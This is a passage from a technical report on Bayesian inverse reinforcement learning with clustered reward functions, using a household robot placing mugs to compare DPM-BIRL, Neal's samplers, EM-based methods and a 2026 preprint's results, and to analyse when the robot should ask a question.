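The shortcut removes most of the penalty for vagueness, because r̂ is chosen after looking at the data. Farah's best-fitting rate is 50%, and using it instead of the average raises the probability of "new" from 21% to 33% after four choices and from 51% to 74% after ten. This change is in the right direction for her, but the same shortcut can mislead for someone who makes the typical cluster A choice for all five kinds of object. If members of cluster B make each of these choices 20% of the time, the exact probability of "new" is 0.9%, but the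 shortcut gives 22%. A normal prior like Choi and Kim's would reduce the effect by pulling r̂ towards typical values, but the approximation still tends to create unnecessary clusters, especially when there are many features to fit.

One test of transfer used a simulated highway with three drivers. Two liked to drive fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right, while the third preferred to go slower and hit other cars. The algorithm learned from three trajectories per driver. On new trajectories, its expected value difference (lower is better) was 0.30 with a normal prior, compared with 0.41 for learning from each trajectory separately. Transfer helped, but every new trajectory came from one of the three known drivers, so the test doesn't show whether the method detects a driver with a new reward function.

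In Choi and Kim's experiment, transfer depended heavily on the clusters. They allowed the earlier method from *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) three clusters, the true number, but it got stuck in poor solutions and found 2.2 on average. Reusing those clusters gave an EVD of 4.14 on the new trajectories, ten times the EVD from ignoring the earlier drivers altogether.

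Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to compare a new trajectory with the known clusters, but they assume that it comes from the same population as the old ones and leave no probability for a new cluster. In Farah's case, this assumption makes the robot more confident in the wrong cluster as it sees more of her choices. It would give cluster B a probability of 61% after four choices and 99% after twenty.

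### Acting before the answer is clear

The robot often has to put a mug somewhere before it knows which cluster a household belongs to. The simplest policy is to pick the most likely cluster and act as if it were certain. Franklin and Frank's agents do this, and they also discard any hypothesis less than a tenth as probable as the best one. If a robot with α = 1 applied that cutoff before seeing any behaviour, it would rule out a new cluster whenever an existing cluster had more than ten members.

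Acting on the most likely cluster also ignores how bad the outcome would be if the context belonged to another cluster. The alternative is to average the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and plan with the average. Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this minimises the expected loss of value. For a fixed policy π, the value is a weighted sum of the rewards, V^π(R) = w_π · R, where the weights w_π depend on how often and how soon the policy reaches each state. The expected value is therefore w_π · E[R], and the policy that maximises it is the best policy for the mean reward E[R].

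That policy may not be the best one for any cluster. Ana's rewards for the kettle, drawer and high cupboard are 2, 0.5 and −2, while Ben's are −2, 0.5 and 2. If a new person is equally likely to be like either of them, the mean rewards are 0, 0.5 and 0, so the robot should use the drawer. The drawer is still best if the probability that the person is like Ana is anywhere between 37.5% and 62.5%. Using the drawer was a mistake when the robot pooled Ana's and Ben's answers, because the robot could have treated their homes differently, but it is a sensible hedge here because the robot doesn't yet know whose home the new one is like.

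The mean makes sense only if the clusters' rewards are on the same scale, and Poddar and colleagues found that learned scales can differ greatly. Suppose the robot has learned Ben's rewards as −20, 5 and 20. His preferences between places are unchanged, but the high cupboard now has the highest mean reward until the robot is at least 86% sure that the new person is like Ana.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the posterior mean includes reward functions that conflict with the observed behaviour. Their example is a row of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other always returns to the left end. The demonstrator always takes the first action, which is optimal. Yet even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for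 the posterior mean stays at the left end once it gets there. The optimal policy for the most probable reward function, the MAP estimate, is the demonstrator's policy.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average loss over the posterior distribution of reward functions. In the example there is one true reward function, and the softmax likelihood leaves some probability that the demonstrator's actions were mistakes. But the objection matters in practice. In Choi and Kim's gridworld tests with the true prior, the MAP estimate lost less value than the mean in all four problem sizes where they could compute both, for example 0.16 against 2.21 in the smallest. With a uniform prior it did better in three of the four. Since they estimated the mean by sampling, some of the gap may come from sampling error. Ramachandran and Amir warn that a MAP estimate represents a posterior with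 several peaks poorly, and a household that might belong to any of several clusters produces a posterior of that kind. Choi and Kim themselves use a mean in their transfer formula.

The robot can also sample a cluster from the posterior and act on it for a while, which is called Thompson sampling. If Ana and Ben are equally likely, this yields 0 on average for the first mug, less than the drawer's 0.5. But if the person's reaction shows whether the guess was right, the robot can place the other nineteen of twenty mugs correctly, for an expected total of 38. Using the drawer every time yields 10, and the robot learns nothing because both kinds of person like the drawer equally well. The theorem about the mean doesn't cover the benefit of learning, because it compares policies that never learn from the response.

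### When to ask

The robot could also just ask. Suppose it is about to treat a household as a member of a known cluster, and the probability that this is a wrong merge is q. Let L_m be the total cost of a wrong merge before someone corrects it, and c the cost of a question, including the annoyance. Merging without asking has an expected cost of q × L_m. If the answer would settle the matter, asking costs c. So the robot should ask, and not merge, when

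q × L_m > c, or equivalently q > c / L_m.

If asking a question has a loss of 1 and a wrong merge has a loss of 10, the threshold is 10%. If the object is medicine and a wrong merge might leave it within a toddler's reach, L_m could be 1,000 and the threshold 0.1%. A long stay also lowers the threshold, because the robot incurs the loss from asking only once but the loss from a wrong merge with every mug.

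The robot has a third option, which is to open a new cluster without asking. If a needless split costs L_s, this has an expected cost of (1 − q) × L_s when there is only one plausible known cluster. Asking is then worthwhile only for q between c / L_m and 1 − c / L_s. With c = 1, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a wrong merge | Cost of a needless split | Merge if q is | Ask if q is | Open a new cluster if q is |
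|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | below 10% | 10–90% | above 90% |
| 10 | 2 | below 10% | 10–50% | above 50% |
| 2 | 10 | below 50% | 50–90% | above 90% |

If asking a question incurs a loss of at least L_m L_s / (L_m + L_s), asking is never the best choice, and the robot should merge if q is below L_s / (L_m + L_s) and split otherwise. With L_m = 10 and L_s = 2, that threshold is 17%, compared with 50% if both mistakes were equally bad.

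Whether a wrong merge or a needless split is worse depends on the task. Franklin and Frank note that confusing two clusters may do no harm if they call for similar behaviour. They also built a series of six rooms in which a wrong door sends the agent back to the start, so learning from scratch takes more steps with each room. An agent that reused nothing took about 4.5 times as many steps as the better of their two clustering agents. There, a needless split could easily do more harm than a wrong merge.

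With several known clusters, q includes the probability that a context belongs to another known cluster as well as the probability that it belongs to a new one. After Farah's four choices, cluster B is the most likely, but q is 52%, with 31% for cluster A and 21% for a new cluster. If the loss is 10 for a wrong merge, 2 for a needless split and 1 for a question, the expected loss is 5.2 for merging her with cluster B, 1.6 for opening a new cluster and 1 for asking, so the robot should ask. After twenty choices, the expected loss from opening a new cluster is only 0.2, so the robot should open one without asking. If nothing has to be put away yet, the robot can also wait and watch, which may have a lower expected loss than opening a cluster or asking.

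An answer rarely resolves all of the robot's uncertainty. If it removes only half of the expected loss, it justifies only half the burden of asking that a complete answer would. Farah can't say which cluster she belongs to, so the robot has to ask about something on which the clusters disagree. To learn whether she is more like Ana or Ben, it should ask whether mugs go by the kettle or in the high cupboard. If she says "by the kettle", she could still belong to a new cluster whose members agree with Ana only about mugs.

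## Sampling clusters and rewards together

The robot has to find clusters in unlabelled recordings before it can compare a new household with them. This task is circular because the robot has to group Ana's and Carla's recordings to estimate the reward function they share, but grouping the recordings requires some estimate of what each person wants.

In principle, Bayes' rule handles both problems at once. The robot would list every way of dividing the recordings into clusters and compute a probability for each. There are 5 ways to divide three recordings, 4,213,597 ways to divide twelve, and about 52 trillion ways to divide twenty. To score even one division, the robot would have to average the likelihood of each cluster's recordings over all the reward functions the base distribution allows.

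In Farah's case that average had an exact formula because the prior was conjugate to the likelihood (their mathematical forms matched). The softmax likelihood has no convenient conjugate prior, and evaluating it requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward function. In the gridworld that Choi and Kim used, a reward function has 16 weights. Trying ten values for each weight would mean solving 10¹⁶ planning problems, which would take more than 300,000 years at a thousand per second. Neal considers exact computation infeasible for any Dirichlet process mixture with more than a few observations.

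Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the enumeration. The algorithm starts from one guess about the clusters and rewards and repeatedly proposes small random changes. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that ensures that, in the long run, the time it spends at each guess is proportional to that guess's posterior probability. If Ana's and Carla's recordings share a cluster 80% of the time, the estimated probability that they share a reward function is 80%.

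### Choi and Kim's algorithm

Choi and Kim published the first such sampler for clustering reward functions in 2012 and called it DPM-BIRL, for Dirichlet process mixture and Bayesian IRL. In each pass through the data, it does the following:

1. It takes one trajectory at a time and proposes a cluster for it from the restaurant rule, using the other trajectories' current clusters. If the proposal is a new cluster, it draws a reward function for it from the base distribution.
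2. It accepts the proposal with probability min{1, P(X | r_proposed) / P(X | r_current)}, where X is the trajectory. Otherwise the trajectory stays where it is.
3. After going through all the trajectories, it proposes a small change to each cluster's reward function and accepts or rejects that too.

The second step is a case of the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which normally compares the posterior probabilities of the two states and corrects for how often the algorithm proposes each one. Here the proposals come from the prior, so the prior and the correction cancel, and the step compares only the likelihoods.

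For example, suppose Farah's home is currently in cluster B, and the robot has seen her four evenly split choices. Cluster A has six other homes and cluster B has three, with α = 1. The sampler proposes A with probability 60%. The likelihood of her choices is 0.0081 under A and 0.0256 under B, so the sampler accepts the move 32% of the time, and her home switches to A in 19% of passes. From A, the sampler proposes B with probability 30% and always accepts. The home therefore spends about 0.63 times as long in A as in B, which agrees with the exact probabilities of 31% and 48% from Bayes' rule.

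The third step uses the gradient, which is the direction in which the posterior probability of the reward function rises fastest:

r* = r + (τ²/2) ∇log f(r) + τε.

Here f(r) is the likelihood of all the cluster's trajectories multiplied by the prior, τ is a step size, and ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A second Metropolis-Hastings test corrects for the proposals' bias towards one direction.

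Suppose a cluster's members chose the counter over the cupboard 12 times out of 60. Let r be the counter's reward minus the cupboard's, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With τ = 0.2, a sampler at r = 0 proposes values around −0.36. Near the most probable value, −1.35, the gradient is close to zero, so the sampler moves mostly at random. It needs this randomness to explore the range of plausible values.

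### Why new clusters are hard to open

DPM-BIRL updates clusters with the fifth of the eight algorithms in Neal's review, making one proposal per trajectory in each pass. Neal wrote the later algorithms for models without a conjugate prior, where the sampler has to draw a new cluster's parameters before it can test them. When there are many parameters, most draws fit poorly.

Suppose nine homes form one cluster, and for each of ten kinds of object its members pick the usual place 80% of the time. A tenth household makes twenty choices for each kind of object and picks the usual place every time. If a new cluster's rate for each kind of object is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the exact posterior favours a new cluster by about 160,000 to 1. But a randomly drawn set of ten rates nearly always predicts this household worse than the existing cluster does. The sampler would accept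 about one in 7,300 proposals of a new cluster, and with α = 1 it proposes one in only a tenth of passes, so the household would take about 73,000 passes on average to move to a new cluster. The gradient step could quickly improve a mediocre reward function, but only after the sampler has accepted it.

A different problem arises if the sampler draws one new candidate reward function each time it reassigns a trajectory and weighs the candidate against the existing clusters by Bayes' rule. In the rare case that the candidate fits well, the trajectory moves into its own cluster. In the next pass, the sampler discards that reward function, draws another that probably fits badly, and moves the trajectory back. Neal points out that such a chain converges to the wrong distribution, so running it for longer doesn't help. His Algorithm 8 avoids this by drawing m spare candidates, giving each a prior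 weight of α/m, and keeping a lone trajectory's current reward function as one of the candidates. The chain then converges to exactly the right distribution for any m.

Neal compared the samplers by using each to cluster nine numbers with normal distributions. The third column below shows how many passes each sampler needs to produce the equivalent of one independent sample of the number of clusters, and the last column shows how long those passes take.

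| Sampler | Microseconds per pass | Passes per independent sample | Microseconds per independent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 5, four proposals per item | 8.6 | 8.1 | 70 |
| Algorithm 7, which proposes new clusters more often | 8.0 | 6.9 | 55 |
| Algorithm 8, one candidate | 7.9 | 5.2 | 41 |
| Algorithm 8, two candidates | 8.8 | 3.7 | 33 |
| Algorithm 8, thirty candidates | 38.0 | 2.0 | 76 |

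The ranking may not hold for IRL. Neal's program scored each candidate in well under a microsecond, whereas IRL has to solve a planning problem for each one. With 30 trajectories and α = 1, DPM-BIRL draws about one new reward function per pass, while Algorithm 8 with two candidates draws nearly 60. Algorithm 8 will find a good reward function in fewer passes, but each pass takes much longer.

Neal's test also supports the third step of DPM-BIRL. When he left out the step that updates all members of a cluster together, the number of passes per independent sample of one item's parameter rose from 10.2 to 64.1. Without that step, a cluster's members could change their shared parameter only by leaving the cluster one at a time.

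Another remedy is to split a cluster in two, or merge two clusters, in a single move. Neal later developed a sampler of this kind with Jain. *Parallel Clustering of Single Cell Transcriptomic Data with Split-Merge Sampling* (2018) uses these moves to group cells by gene activity, because parameters drawn from the prior usually fit the data poorly and moving one cell at a time takes an extremely large number of steps. Neither DPM-BIRL nor the 2026 sampler described below includes split and merge moves.

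### The cost of planning

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) measured how planning slows a sampler even with a single reward function. With Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm, the time per effectively independent sample rose from 0.86 seconds on a grid of 9 states to 246 seconds on a grid of 144. Using gradients reduced the time on the larger grid to 18 seconds.

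Their own sampler, ValueWalk, took 0.77 seconds on the larger grid. It proposes the Q-values first and works out the rewards from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. This is simple arithmetic, whereas going from rewards to Q-values means planning.

ValueWalk's trick doesn't fit directly into a model like Choi and Kim's, which builds reward functions from a few feature weights. ValueWalk produces a separate reward for every state and action, and most sets of Q-values don't correspond to any choice of feature weights.

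In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replaced sampling with an approximate distribution over Q-values and learned from the raw pixels of two Atari games. They write that MCMC methods, including ValueWalk, still scale poorly beyond small environments. Their method assumes a single reward function, so it would need a clustering step before a robot could use it to tell Ana's home from Ben's.

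### The 2012 experiments

Choi and Kim first tested DPM-BIRL on an 8 × 8 grid divided into 16 blocks, with one weight per block. They generated three reward functions at random, giving each weight an 80% chance of being zero. Each trajectory had 40 steps, and a move failed 20% of the time. They compared DPM-BIRL with separate learning and with Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' finite mixture, limited to three, six or nine clusters. With enough trajectories, DPM-BIRL had a lower EVD and better clusters than the finite mixture at all three limits. It also converged much faster, because the finite mixture solves several complete IRL problems in each iteration, whereas DPM-BIRL only takes a gradient step.

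The second test was the simulated highway from the transfer experiment, where a car chooses among three lanes and two speeds while slower traffic stays in lane. These are the averages over ten datasets, each with twenty new trajectories from one of the drivers:

| Method | EVD on the original trajectories | Clusters found | EVD on new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
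| Finite mixture, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Finite mixture, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The finite mixture did much better when allowed six clusters than when allowed three, although three was the true number. The extra clusters probably helped it escape bad starting positions. The finite mixture's 0.82 has a standard error of 0.53, so a few bad runs may account for most of the gap between it and DPM-BIRL. The comparison with separate learning is more reliable because its standard errors are 0.04 or less. In both tests, the simulated agents had fixed reward functions made from the same features that the learner used. This suits all of these methods, and the tests don't show how well they would work with people.

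The third test used the video game *Mario Bros*. Four players with different styles each provided three trajectories. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the fourth player avoided both and headed for the finish. Choi and Kim had only a simulator of the game and no complete model of it, so they used a different form of IRL that doesn't need one. DPM-BIRL grouped the twelve trajectories into five clusters:

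| Player | Cluster of each trajectory |
|---|---|
| Expert | 1, 1, 1 |
| Coin collector | 1, 2, 2 |
| Enemy killer | 3, 3, 4 |
| Player heading for the finish | 5, 5, 5 |

Choi and Kim count one error, a wrong merge that put the coin collector's trajectory in the expert's cluster. But the sampler also split the enemy killer's trajectories between clusters 3 and 4. This split looks needless, because both clusters reward killing enemies (1.00 in each) and penalise collecting coins (−1.00 and −0.42), and agents acting on the two reward functions collected about the same number of coins (7.6 and 7.9 per level). However, the agent for cluster 4 killed fewer enemies, and the player may have played that level differently.

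If each player counts as one true cluster, DPM-BIRL's ARI is 0.63 by this report's calculation. The finite mixture's is 0.33, whether it was allowed four clusters or eight, even though Choi and Kim restarted it 100 times. DPM-BIRL was clearly better, but its clustering was further from perfect than "one error" suggests. The players' true reward functions are unknown, so the test can't measure how much value either mistake would lose.

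### Two and three experts in 2026

Katupilla and Lakshminath returned to the problem in a July 2026 preprint, with code that anyone can run. Their sampler is based on Neal's Algorithm 8. It updates the rewards by random steps instead of following the gradient, and computes Q-values with 100 rounds of value iteration, a standard planning method. Their benchmark, a grid called ObjectWorld, has 16 features that record the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. Each expert provided ten trajectories of 20 steps.

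In the two-expert test, the sampler settled on two clusters after about 250 passes and reached an ARI of 1.000 after 500. With α set to 5, the prior mean was 8.5 clusters among 20 trajectories, so the data outweighed a prior that strongly favoured more clusters.

The result varied with the length of the run. In separate runs of 300 passes, the same settings gave three clusters and an ARI of 0.458. Setting α to 1 or 3 gave the same ARI, while α = 7 gave 0.667 with four clusters and α = 10 gave 0.547. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest that the sampler was stuck in an intermediate clustering and needed more passes to escape. But in their test of parallel computing, a run with a single worker had an ARI of 0.800 after only 100 passes. The ARI was therefore lower after 300 passes than after 100, before reaching 1.000 in the run of 500, which suggests that luck plays a large part. Each figure seems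 to come from a single run, and the ARI of 1.000 describes only the final state of its run. Showing that α = 5 "robustly recovers" two clusters, as they conclude, would require many runs from different starting points and an average over the states each run visits.

The ARI of 0.58 with three experts came from a grid with no blue objects, so the expert meant to like blue only avoided red. Katupilla and Lakshminath then checked twenty other random grids and found just one with red, blue and black objects. On that grid, the sampler kept merging two of the experts, and the ARI was 0.48. They write that the sampler found three clusters "in all runs", but on this grid it did so only between passes 150 and 250.

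They conclude that the experts behaved too similarly to tell apart and that the sampler was not at fault. The behaviour does overlap, but they ruled out only the choice of α as another explanation. The sampler still moved one trajectory at a time, and they list split and merge moves as future work. Starting the sampler from the true clusters would be a simple check. If it stayed there, the earlier runs had failed to find a good solution. If it left and never came back, the data would be the more likely problem.

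### Correct clusters with poor weights

The two-expert run with the perfect ARI had a weight error of 1.355. Katupilla and Lakshminath define this error as the distance between each expert's true weights and the nearest recovered weights, after scaling both to length 1, averaged over the experts. For two vectors of length 1, the distance d and the cosine of the angle between them are related by

cosine = 1 − d²/2.

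A cosine of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. An error of 1.355 gives a cosine of about 0.08, or an angle of 85 degrees. Because the error is an average of distances, the average cosine can't be higher than this. The cosines were calculated for this report and don't appear in the preprint.

Of two random directions in a space of 16 features, the one nearer to an expert's weights has a cosine of about 0.14 with them on average. By this measure, the recovered rewards were no better than chance, although every trajectory was in the right cluster. The 300-pass runs, which had poor clusters, had a lower error of 1.054, equivalent to a cosine of 0.44.

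The sampler can sort the trajectories correctly even with poor reward functions, as long as each trajectory is more probable under its own cluster's reward function than under the other cluster's. For example, if a poor reward function gives each of an expert's 20 actions a probability of 30%, and the other cluster's gives 25%, the whole trajectory is 38 times as probable under the first.

The error of 1.355 also conflicts with Katupilla and Lakshminath's statement in the preprint that the sampler recovered the red and blue weights accurately and left the other 14 near zero. If the true red and blue weights were 1 and −1, and the recovered weights differed only by 0.1 on each of the other features, the error would be about 0.26. Either they didn't compute 1.355 the way they describe, or the recovered weights were much worse than they say. Rerunning the code could settle this.

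Even if the number is right, it may overstate the harm, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. If every cell has exactly one nearest colour, adding 1 to the weights of all eight nearest colours raises every cell's reward equally and changes no decision. Yet this change lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.45 for an expert with weights of 1 on red and −1 on blue. The weight for blue also has no effect on a grid without blue objects, so data from that grid can't correct it. Katupilla and Lakshminath don't report the EVD, so the practical harm is unknown.

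Errors in the reward weights can still matter when a robot works in a second home. Suppose Ana's home has no cast-iron pan, so the reward weight for cast-iron pans is just a random draw from the prior. A wrong weight is harmless there, but Carla's home has such a pan, and the robot may put it in the dishwasher even if it correctly assigns Carla to Ana's cluster.

### Sixteen workers

Katupilla and Lakshminath also tried to speed up the sampler by dividing the trajectories among several workers, which are separate processes on the same machine. Each worker makes one pass over its own trajectories, and the program then combines the results. For 100 passes with two experts, they report:

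| Workers | Seconds | ARI | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 0.800 | 1.182 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.905 | 1.370 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 0.457 | 1.152 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 0.140 | 1.189 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.035 | 1.169 |

The clusters split because the program, when combining results, treats two workers' clusters as the same only if all their weights agree to within 0.000001. But each worker updates the weights with its own random steps, whose standard deviation is 0.01. If two workers start with the same cluster and either accepts a step, the program will count two clusters. With 16 workers, each had only one or two of the 20 trajectories, and the program ended up with 16 to 18 clusters. In the household robot example, nearly every home would have its own reward function.

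The weight error stays steady as the number of clusters grows, which Katupilla and Lakshminath take as evidence that each worker infers rewards accurately. This evidence is weak because the error was high throughout, with cosines between 0.06 and 0.34. The error is also calculated from the nearest recovered weights, so extra clusters make a close match more likely. The best of 16 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.4.

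One proposal is to let the workers assign trajectories in parallel while a single process updates the weights and sends them to all the workers. An older solution, in *Exact and Efficient Parallel Inference for Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2012), keeps all members of a cluster on the same processor, so no two processors hold different versions of it. The sampler occasionally moves data between processors and still targets the exact posterior. *ClusterCluster* (2013) reports gains with up to 32 workers on a million data points in 512 clusters, with no slowdown in finding the clusters. There is much less to gain with only 20 trajectories, and even in Katupilla and Lakshminath's test, 16 workers took longer than eight.

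## Faster inference and unannounced changes of reward

A sampler keeps moving between groupings and never settles on one. Optimisation methods give up that range of answers and improve a single guess about the clusters and rewards until it stops changing. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did this with expectation maximisation (EM) for a fixed number of clusters. The algorithm repeats two steps:

- The E step computes z_ij, the probability that trajectory i belongs to cluster j. It multiplies the cluster's current share of the trajectories, ρ_j, by the likelihood of the trajectory under the cluster's reward function, then rescales so that each trajectory's probabilities add up to 1.
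- The M step sets each share to the average of its probabilities, ρ_j = Σ_i z_ij / N for N trajectories. It then refits each reward function by IRL, giving trajectory i the weight z_ij.

Suppose the robot has seen ten choices in each of four homes. Two households each used the counter nine times, and the other two each used it twice. EM starts with two clusters of equal share and initial counter rates of 60% and 50%. After one round the rates are 76% and 34%, and after two they are 90% and 20%. But if both rates start at 50%, every home belongs equally to both clusters, so both rates move to the pooled 55% and never separate.

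Random starting values prevent an exact tie, but EM can still get stuck. With three kinds of household, two reward functions may split one kind between them while the third covers the other two. EM can't leave this solution because it would have to pass through a worse fit, and it only moves to better ones. This may be why the method found too few clusters in Choi and Kim's highway test.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested EM on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed five clusters, and EM produced two distinct policies and three needless copies, which the researchers sorted out by hand. EM gave one ambiguous path a 30% probability of coming from the expert who avoided puddles, which is more useful than assigning the path to a single expert.

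In the second test, one person acted out four styles of driving in a simulator. For a new recording in one of those styles, EM with six clusters did better than learning from that recording alone or from all the recordings pooled together.

A better starting point can also help EM. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) clusters the demonstrations by their features before any IRL. For the robot, this could mean grouping homes by how often mugs end up near the kettle, then starting EM from those groups.

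### One gradient step per round

EM is slow because each M step solves a complete IRL problem for every cluster. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2018) avoids this by improving the rewards only slightly before updating the clusters. It also uses the CRP instead of fixing the number of clusters.

Their rewards come from maximum-entropy IRL, which scores whole trajectories. If chance plays no part in where actions lead, the probability of a trajectory X with total reward R(X) is

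P(X) = exp(R(X)) / Σ exp(R(X′)), with the sum running over all possible trajectories X′.

For each feature, the gradient is the feature's average value in the demonstrations minus the average value that the current weights predict. If mugs end up near the kettle in 90% of demonstrations and the current weights predict 60%, the weight for "mug near kettle" rises in proportion to the 30-point gap.

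Each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. It draws one spare reward function from the prior.
2. For each demonstration, it computes the probability of each cluster by Bayes' rule, with the spare as the new cluster.
3. It resamples the demonstration's cluster memberships from these probabilities, which tends to remove clusters with very little support.
4. It moves each remaining cluster's weights one gradient step.

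Rajasekaran and colleagues prove that a single gradient step is enough for EM to converge, though possibly only to a local optimum. The spare reward function is still drawn at random, so creating a good new cluster remains difficult when there are many features.

On an 8 × 8 grid, the algorithm took 7 rounds on average to find the right number of clusters, compared with 13 for DPM-BIRL. But the data consisted of three trajectories, each from a different reward function, so the test doesn't show whether the algorithm groups trajectories that belong together.

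A driving test on a grid did require the algorithm to group demonstrations, 25 from an aggressive driver and 25 from an evasive one. The algorithm started with many clusters and reached the correct two in fewer than 20 rounds. A version fixed at two clusters often put all 50 demonstrations into one. A round took 1.4 seconds at first and 0.91 seconds later, compared with 0.4 seconds for learning a single reward function. Values of α from 3 to 10 gave similar results, while with lower values the algorithm tended to get stuck early.

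The last test used simulated robot cars, again with 25 demonstrations of each style. The algorithm found five clusters, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. The two largest matched the two styles. Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute the other ten demonstrations to inconsistencies in the program that generated them, and consider it a strength that the algorithm separated them. This helps if the aim is to learn the two main styles, but a household robot using the algorithm would treat a fifth of its demonstrations as evidence of three more reward functions.

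### An entropy penalty instead of a Dirichlet process

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) goes further and combines clustering and reward learning in one optimisation problem. It uses maximum entropy rather than the step-by-step softmax because the probability the softmax gives a path depends on where the choices occur along it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from the dishwasher to the cupboard. One leaves by the left door, while the other two leave by the right door and divide later. The softmax gives the left route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third.

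Their objective sums the entropies of the clusters' trajectory distributions and subtracts the entropy of the cluster shares, H(π) = −Σ π_d log π_d, where π_d is the share of cluster d. H(π) is 0 if one cluster contains everything, 0.69 for two equal clusters and 1.39 for four, so subtracting it favours fewer clusters.

This term reproduces part of the CRP's effect, the penalty on splitting trajectories between clusters. With α = 1 and twenty trajectories, the CRP makes a single cluster about 920,000 times as probable as any particular even split into two. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 13.7, or 0.69 per trajectory, which matches the entropy of two equal shares. But the new objective has no α and no base distribution, so it doesn't give the probability that the next household needs a new reward function, and the programmer has to set a maximum number of clusters.

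The test domain was a simulated robot arm that removes blemished onions from a table. The demonstrator either picked up and inspected each onion or rolled its gripper over many at once, which is faster but less accurate. Of 24 onions, 12 were blemished. The table shows how many blemished and good onions ended up in the bin:

| Behaviour learned by | Inspecting: blemished, good | Rolling: blemished, good |
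|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator (for comparison) | 4, 0 | 8, 4 |
| Maximum-entropy multi-task IRL | 3, 0 | 6, 4 |
| DPM-BIRL | 2, 0 | 5, 5 |
| EM | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |

The new method came closest to the demonstrator, but in each column the three methods differ by at most one onion of each kind. The loss of value from acting on the learned rewards, averaged over five runs, is stronger evidence. It was consistently lower for the new method than for DPM-BIRL, and much higher for EM, probably because of local optima. The new method found two clusters in most runs, but in a few it found only one, wrongly merging the two techniques. Its inspecting robot also sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly, because the method had learned too low a weight for the feature meant to prevent this.

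All these methods have trouble with behaviour that several reward functions share. If Ana and Ben both hang towels on the rail, a recording of someone hanging up a towel fits either of them. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) include such shared demonstrations in the problem they try to solve in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*.

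### Keeping a short list of groupings

EM and its successors go through the whole dataset repeatedly. A robot that meets homes one at a time could instead keep a list of possible groupings and update it at each new home. Franklin and Frank do this in their simulations. When a context arrives, they extend every grouping on the list in each possible way, either adding the context to an existing cluster or starting a new one. Without pruning, the list would grow from 1 grouping after the first home to 52 after the fifth. They keep it short by dropping any grouping less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one.

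A dropped grouping can't return, so the order of the homes matters. Suppose there are eight kinds of object, each with two possible places. Ana and Ben each have a usual place for each kind and use it 90% of the time. They agree on seven kinds and disagree about mugs. The robot watches both of them for months, but sees only one choice per kind of object from a third person, Gita. All eight of her choices match Ben's usual places. For a new cluster, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and α = 1.

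If the robot meets Ana first and Gita second, it considers two groupings with equal prior probability. Gita's choices have a likelihood of 0.9⁷ × 0.1 = 0.048 if she shares Ana's reward function, and 0.5⁸ = 0.004 if she has her own. Separate clusters are only 8% as probable as a shared one, so the robot drops that grouping. Then Ben arrives, and his mugs rule out putting him with Ana. The only grouping left has Ben in his own cluster and Ana and Gita wrongly merged in another, and the robot is now certain of it.

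If it observes Ana, Ben and then Gita, it can compare Gita with both. Her choices have a likelihood of 0.9⁸ = 0.43 under Ben's reward function, so the probability that she belongs to Ben's cluster is 89%, compared with 10% for Ana's and 1% for a new one. Exact inference gives the same probabilities whatever order the three are observed in, because the prior is exchangeable.

The false certainty also affects whether the robot asks questions. In the first order, the robot puts the probability of a wrong merge at zero, so it never asks Gita about her mugs. A cutoff of one twentieth would have kept the right option here, but in other cases the right option would fall below even that.

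### Changes within a recording

So far we have assumed that a reward function can change only between contexts. But in a single recording, Ana may carry a mug to the kettle and then take a towel to the bathroom. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Michini and How, uses the CRP to cluster individual steps, each made up of a state and the action taken there. Each cluster's reward function is positive at one place (the subgoal) and zero everywhere else.

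Their sampler alternates between choosing a subgoal for each cluster and a cluster for each step. They assume that the demonstrator reaches every subgoal at some point, so only visited places can be subgoals, and they can do all the planning beforehand, once per visited place. On a 20 × 20 grid, this planning took 15.3 seconds, but each round then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.16 to 3.27 for three methods with a single reward function. The time saved per round makes up for the longer preparation after 5 to 16 rounds.

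In one test, a simulated demonstrator visited four subgoals in a loop. The sampler recovered all four, while the three single-reward methods failed to converge. Such methods have difficulty with a loop because the best direction from a given place depends on which subgoal comes next.

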